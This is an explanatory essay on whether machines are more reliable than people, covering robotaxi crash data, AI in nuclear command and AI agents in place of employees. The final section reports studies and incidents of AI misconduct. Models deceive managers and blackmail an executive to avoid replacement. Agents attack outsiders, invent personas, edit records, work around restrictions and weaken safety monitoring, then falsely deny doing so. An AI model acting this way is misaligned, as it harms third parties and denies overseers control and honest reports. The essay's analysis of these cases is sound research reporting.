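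Even a perfect count of drivers' errors would leave out the crashes that drivers avoid. According to figures cited by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, 10.5 million American vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one for about every 300,000 miles. Nobody records how often drivers avoided a crash over those miles, for example by slowing down when a ball rolled into the road.

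Suppose that for every 100 crashes, drivers avoid crashing in 9,900 other dangerous situations. Suppose also that a driverless car makes none of the errors behind 94 of those crashes, but crashes in one in 100 of the situations that drivers handle safely. It would prevent 94 crashes and cause 99. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the 94 per cent figure, so the figure can't show that driverless cars would be safer.

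### A third of crashes, or 72 per cent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, went back to the same survey in 2020. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how IIHS researchers sorted drivers' errors into five types: perceiving, predicting, planning, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacity through drink, drugs, illness or sleep. They then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with sensors that never failed.

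Driverless cars should prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that came only from errors of perception and the 10 per cent that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people. Planning errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, contributed to about 40 per cent of crashes, and a passenger in a hurry might want a driverless car to make the same choices.

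A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers replied that the vehicles would also avoid speeding and breaking other traffic laws. Fudzilla reports the consortium's estimate that this would raise the preventable share of crashes to 72 per cent. The two sides disagreed less about the crashes than about how companies would program their cars. The IIHS researchers had also said that cars could prevent more crashes if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Only counting crashes per mile once the cars were on the road could show what designers would do. This also solves the counting problem, because the total includes any new crashes the cars cause.

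### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
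| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent, those that injured cyclists 86 per cent and those that injured motorcyclists 82 per cent.

The first row of the table works out at about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, assuming the benchmark is right.

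Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, but did not do the same for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

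Both adjustments are reasonable, but they favour Waymo, so a benchmark without them is a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, used unadjusted police records for the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, again excluding freeways. Human drivers there had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55 per cent lower than the study's human rate. The comparison is rough because the years and the mix of cities differ.

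Teoh and his colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. Because Waymo has to report far smaller crashes than a person would, they read the description of each one and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than the human one (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent). The rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81 per cent lower (interval, 68 to 89 per cent).

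The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

The types of crash are also consistent with the software preventing them. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, but a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

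### What the critics say

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so some of the fall in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt rather than from better driving. Empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. The crash rate of sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average also includes old cars, so a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than the recent models.

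Deaths are so rare that Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them, even after 271 million miles. Koopman objected to the company's message that it was already saving lives in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it has since covered roughly the distance he had in mind. But its record includes a death in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

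No similar evidence exists for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that all the companies have, but this method cannot show how often they crash. Waymo's figures are therefore evidence about one company's cars on city streets. For those cars, they are the strongest support for the reliability claim in any field where people have made it. This is because they come from normal service, include the machine's new mistakes as well as the old human ones, and hold up when people outside the company count the crashes.

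### Failures that human drivers did not have

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still call Waymo's data incomplete. For example, a driverless car that blocks an ambulance can do serious harm without appearing in any crash report.

The worst known case of a new kind of failure involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car then steered towards the kerb, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues think this probably injured her further. A human driver who had stopped would almost certainly have known that there was a person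 under the car.

The next day, Cruise's staff played regulators a video of the crash over a poor internet connection without mentioning the dragging, which they also left out of their first report to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month. With no driver in the car, the company had the most to lose from a mistake, so there was still a temptation to hide one.

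Waymo's cars also depend on people, though remote staff only answer the cars' requests for help and do not steer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff fell behind on these requests, and cars stood in the intersections until Waymo suspended the service. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights without trouble that day. That total does not reflect the common-cause failure, in which a single power cut produced requests from across the fleet at the same time, and the team was only large enough for ordinary days.

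### Passing school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move. All 3,067 vehicles with the release had the fault. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt.

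Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and had corrected all 3,067 cars by 17 November, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo thought the repair was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued, however. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus while it was stopped.

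In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If the repair was inadequate, every car that received it still had the fault.

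### Freeways

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results are not evidence of safety on freeways, where its cars have recently begun to drive. In a June 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that the cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

In November, California barred the company from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, officials said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. They called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

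Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Most human drivers understand a row of cones or a raised hand without special training, an ability that crash statistics don't measure.

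### Cars that still need a driver

Unlike Waymo's cars, most automated cars on the road need a human driver. Tesla's Autopilot and similar systems from Ford and General Motors steer and control the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people are bad at this kind of supervision, so Waymo's results are not evidence that these cars are safe.

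In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a damaged barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that the system had steered the car out of its lane and the driver had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board also criticised Tesla's methods for checking that drivers were paying attention.

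NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's cars in general. In April 2024 it closed an investigation that reviewed 956 crashes, and reported at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the crashes to judge when an attentive driver could have seen the danger. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is normally plenty of time to brake.

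Tesla publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot crash much less often per mile than the average American car. But people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway, and Tesla has not adjusted for this, as Waymo does for the streets its cars use. In regulators' figures, Tesla's cars account for most reported crashes with partial automation, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. Neither set of figures shows whether the same person is safer with Autopilot than without it.

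In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy four months later, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

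## AI in nuclear command, 2019 to 2026

In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence proposed that the United States consider letting AI order its retaliation to a nuclear attack. Waymo can count its cars' crashes over millions of miles a week, but there is no similar record of how often a machine would misjudge such an attack, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

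### An American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, took their title from the Soviet Perimeter system, which could order retaliation after the leaders had died. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and order it in time.
2. That time is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might need six, and radar might miss a stealthy one.
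3. A president may soon be unable to decide in time, and an enemy who knows this may risk a first strike.
4. The president could instead choose the responses in advance. AI would then detect the attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and give the order.

They mainly wanted to overcome human slowness, rather than error or disobedience. Their system would go further than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, by acting on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

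A president who chooses a response before an attack has more time to think but less evidence. For example, a president who had approved a response to 200 missiles before the false alarm of June 1980 could not have taken into account that NORAD's own screen showed no missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin offered AI as one of four options. The others were forces that could survive a surprise attack, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, and missiles placed near an enemy's borders to push it into arms talks. They called AI "no panacea" and wrote that it might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree".

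### The replies

O'Brien (2019) denied in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat had changed much. Russia's new hypersonic glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but he pointed out that it is slower over a long flight, which gives a president more time. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive in any case.

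He also doubted that a machine's data would be reliable. Before a war, an enemy has strong reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it will attack the sensors and the communication lines. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat everyone at the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the stones are. A system cautious enough to ignore doubtful or missing data might be no faster than the people it replaced.

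The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that developers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated attacks because they lack real examples. The exercise that appeared on NORAD's live screens in November 1979 might have perfectly matched what such a system had been trained to identify as an attack.

Testing would be just as hard. In 1979 and 1980 American officers had to judge a possible attack nearly 100 times a year. At that rate, a machine that wrongly retaliated in one of every 10,000 cases would start a nuclear war about once a century. Reducing the risk to one war in 10,000 years would require an error rate of one in a million. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need the machine to handle about 3 million realistic alarms without a mistake.

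The proposal's claim about credibility has some support. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when backed by an automated system, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. But the same feature could help an aggressor, and an article in War on the Rocks warns that countries could use automated launch systems for offensive aims as well as defence. If two rivals had such systems, a false alarm could also cause one system to launch a real attack, to which the other would respond.

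Hacking is another danger. An intruder might be able to misuse a system that launches on its own assessment just by forging its sensor data, without stealing launch codes or deceiving a president.

Peter W. Singer of New America, a think tank, told Motherboard that the article contained an even worse idea than AI: the option of a first strike based on intelligence warnings.

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had turned his article with McGiffin into a straw man. They had chosen its provocative title to draw attention to an ageing command system. He accepted that AI had serious limits but did not expect them all to last ten years. He objected that sceptics demanded perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. In his view, layers of security had prevented nuclear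 disasters, and AI would need them too.

Lowther was right to expect rapid progress, and it is fair to compare AI with flawed people. But better AI does not change the lack of a record of real attacks. Layers of protection also work only if they can fail separately, and a system that detects, decides and gives the order would combine several layers in one machine.

### Five jobs for AI

The launch decision is only one of the jobs that AI could do in nuclear command:

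| Job | Human failing it should cure | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: finding missiles in satellite and radar data | Missing a signal among too much data | Misreading an object unlike those in its training |
| Warning: judging whether an attack is real | Slow or panicked judgement | A confident mistake about the enemy's intentions |
| Planning: preparing options | Overlooking facts or alternatives | A menu that omits the best choice |
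| Communication: keeping networks working and secure | Noticing faults and intruders too late | Blocking a genuine order as suspicious |
| Launch: choosing and ordering the response | Delay, refusal or the death of leaders | Retaliation for an attack that never happened |

There is a good case for using AI in sensing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not, which should reduce false alarms. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

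O'Brien, who opposed automatic launch, also wanted AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that the pictures together suggested nuclear warheads had arrived there.

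*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in planning and in predictive maintenance (servicing equipment before it fails). Mistakes in maintenance are usually easier to correct than mistakes about an attack.

Agahi is more cautious about using AI for early warning. Detecting a launch is a technical problem, but deciding whether it is a threat requires political and military context that AI may lack. Stanislav Petrov drew on such context in 1983. A modern language model could probably repeat his reasoning because his story is famous, but that would not show how it would judge an alarm unlike his.

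### When a person decides on a machine's information

A rule that a person must decide to launch covers only the last job in the table. By then, AI may have detected a possible missile attack, estimated the chance that it is real, and drawn up the options for responding. The president could reject all of this, but might have only minutes to decide and no other account of events.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders can't follow them without it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people who act on a model's advice with little thought in effect let the model decide. Automation bias makes this more likely.

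AI could also deprive officers of the second source of information that let NORAD recognise false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss. If officers saw only the combined result, a software fault could affect all their information, and they would have nothing to check it against. Keeping at least one source of raw data outside the AI system would preserve that safeguard.

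### Language models in crisis games

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave in fictional crises. Rivera and colleagues had one model play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. They ran this simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations. The countries built up their forces with every model, and escalation often came in sudden jumps. One model, which had no safety training, generated "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike.

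Few of these experiments include people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion or just state a team's decisions.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

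The game's rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and nuclear weapons gave an extra advantage against conventional forces, so using them could help a model win. By Payne's count, full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases the model had chosen a less extreme action and the game's random accidents raised it to that level.

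Instructions can also make models more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut it by up to 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored well. If fewer than 50 extra words can lower a model's escalation score, a careless or hostile user may be able to raise it just as easily.

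The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. In another test, with English prompts, it chose to launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models chose to launch in most runs whatever the language. Touchent made launching the winning move, ruled out retaliation and presented the task as a board game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

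The largest experiment used multiple-choice questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. The nuclear results of four of these experiments look very different:

| Experiment | Amount of play | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations | 0 to 0.2% of actions by models with safety training; about 7% by the one without |
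| Payne | 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | Launch in 0 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | About 380,000 answers | Threat or use in 8 to 23% of crisis answers, depending on the model; use in under 2% |

Some of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rules, the models and the pressure of a continuing contest.

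These rates therefore cannot predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The evidence of inconsistency is stronger because it comes from several designs. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Lowther and McGiffin had valued AI for weighing alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner", but an unemotional model can still give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so human experts might be just as inconsistent.

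### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some such commitment.

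New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the American and Chinese statement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are unlikely to give up the power to decide on nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that Biden and Xi would never have considered giving it up. That claim would not hold for leaders in general, since Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter before deciding against it.

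The US defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 contains a similar principle, that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to act in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties. The government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers warning as well as launch. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that current American AI policy does not explain how it applies to nuclear command.

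In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

Observers disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear work. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work. They noted some progress, for example in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Three months later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command.

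Part of the difference comes from definitions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as parts of the nuclear enterprise, and AI is already common in those areas. The American warning projects that Agahi describes were plans or software in development. There is no public evidence that any country has let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

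The Arms Control Association considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but not sufficient, because states have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it. It wants the nuclear powers to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants each nuclear power to carry out regular independent reviews of its nuclear systems, taking account of AI.

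The Arms Control Association also urges governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would leave more time to check a machine's warning. Lowther and McGiffin's first option, building forces that could survive a surprise attack, would also reduce the pressure to decide quickly, without automating the launch. They objected that it would mean accepting many American deaths before any response, and would radically change a modernisation plan that would already cost $494 billion over ten years.

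## AI agents in the place of employees, 2023 to 2026

Companies and governments already give AI agents email accounts, confidential files and the authority to act. An agent's job can be almost anything someone can describe in writing, so the agent may need as much access as a senior employee. All three human failings (error and fatigue, betrayal, and refusal) therefore matter here.

The people who sell or promote these agents make the reliability claim most plainly. In late 2024 Artisan, a San Francisco start-up whose software writes sales emails, put up billboards with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". On one of them it promised that its AI workers "won't complain about work-life balance". Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made larger promises.

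### An incorruptible minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and award all the government's contracts with private companies. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* described Diella as "impervious to bribes, threats, or attempts to curry favour". It noted that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk of someone manipulating the system.

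The appointment changed less than the announcement suggested. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella really made decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Diella had started as a chatbot on a government website in January 2025. In November 2026, it still appeared as a minister in a video about a new centralised purchasing system, which 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* covered. The government has published no record of tenders that Diella decided, so nobody can say whether it makes them less corrupt.

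In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a network of investigative journalists' findings on the case. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They charged the director, the deputy director and two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The investigation was still open in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

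Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times also traces a fabricated story about the virtual minister that Russian propaganda spread.

Even if every accusation is true, Diella did not fail, because it did not award those contracts. The case still matters, because a contractor who cannot bribe a program can bribe the people who write its rules or maintain it. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Even a program that could not be corrupted would not have protected him, because its only information would have been that he had withdrawn his appeals.

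Calling a system incorruptible may also make it harder to challenge. A researcher quoted by Channels TV objected to the idea "that the machine is perfect, and we cannot go against its decisions anyway". A losing bidder can accuse an official of taking a bribe, but has no obvious complaint against a program the government has declared incorruptible.

### Betrayal without greed

Experiments suggest that a goal and some pressure can be enough to make an AI employee betray its employer. People who argue that it cannot do so assume that betrayal needs a human motive, such as debt or resentment.

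In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader at an invented firm. The firm was doing badly, and its manager wanted better results. A colleague then gave GPT-4 a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip, although management disapproved of insider trading, and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to the manager. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it had no career to protect, which was Nick Leeson's motive for hiding his losses at Barings.

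In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a much larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the agent with a newer system. In another, a supposed competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints. The researchers varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, which was usually to serve American interests. They ran each version 100 times per model. These are the results for eight of the 16:

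| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

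When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, which leaked once. The models were therefore not malicious in general. Leaking also depended on the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

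The researchers also tried a written rule, which is probably what an employer would try first. They instructed Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information to outsiders. The blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent, but the leak rate fell only from 96 to 75 per cent, so the rule would not be much of a safeguard against leaks.

The set-ups were contrived, as Anthropic largely concedes. Its researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach, which closed off the honest options. They also mentioned the affair close to the planned replacement, which may have worked as a hint to use one against the other. The study had no human comparison group. An employer therefore cannot use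 the rates to estimate how many agents would blackmail somebody in a year of ordinary office work. The results do refute the claim that software is incapable of blackmail, because one good counterexample is enough to do so.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. More realistic tests might therefore produce more blackmail. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached in each run, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

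Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's statement that its newer models no longer make blackmail threats at all. The company blames the original problem on online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The improvement is large, but the test is now widely known. Follow-up case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe different failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a human colleague.

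### Incidents on real systems

In the summer of 2026, agents under test began to act against real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case at the institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. In July its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but they had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

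In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. One Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

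AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means. The staff also hadn't thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

It is also unclear whether the agent believed the situation was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the software site was "genuinely real", but adds that the agent apparently thought the developers were part of the test. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that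 such an attack would be harmful. This is a problem for screening by interview, one of the methods the American nuclear forces used on their crews, because the model could call an attack harmful and still carry it out.

Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents a few days before AISI. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The company told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave them access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models carried on as if the exercise were not connected to the real world, the reverse of NORAD's 1979 accident.

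Confusion about a simulation does not explain all the incidents disclosed later. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. ABC News describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that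 it had no satisfying explanation.

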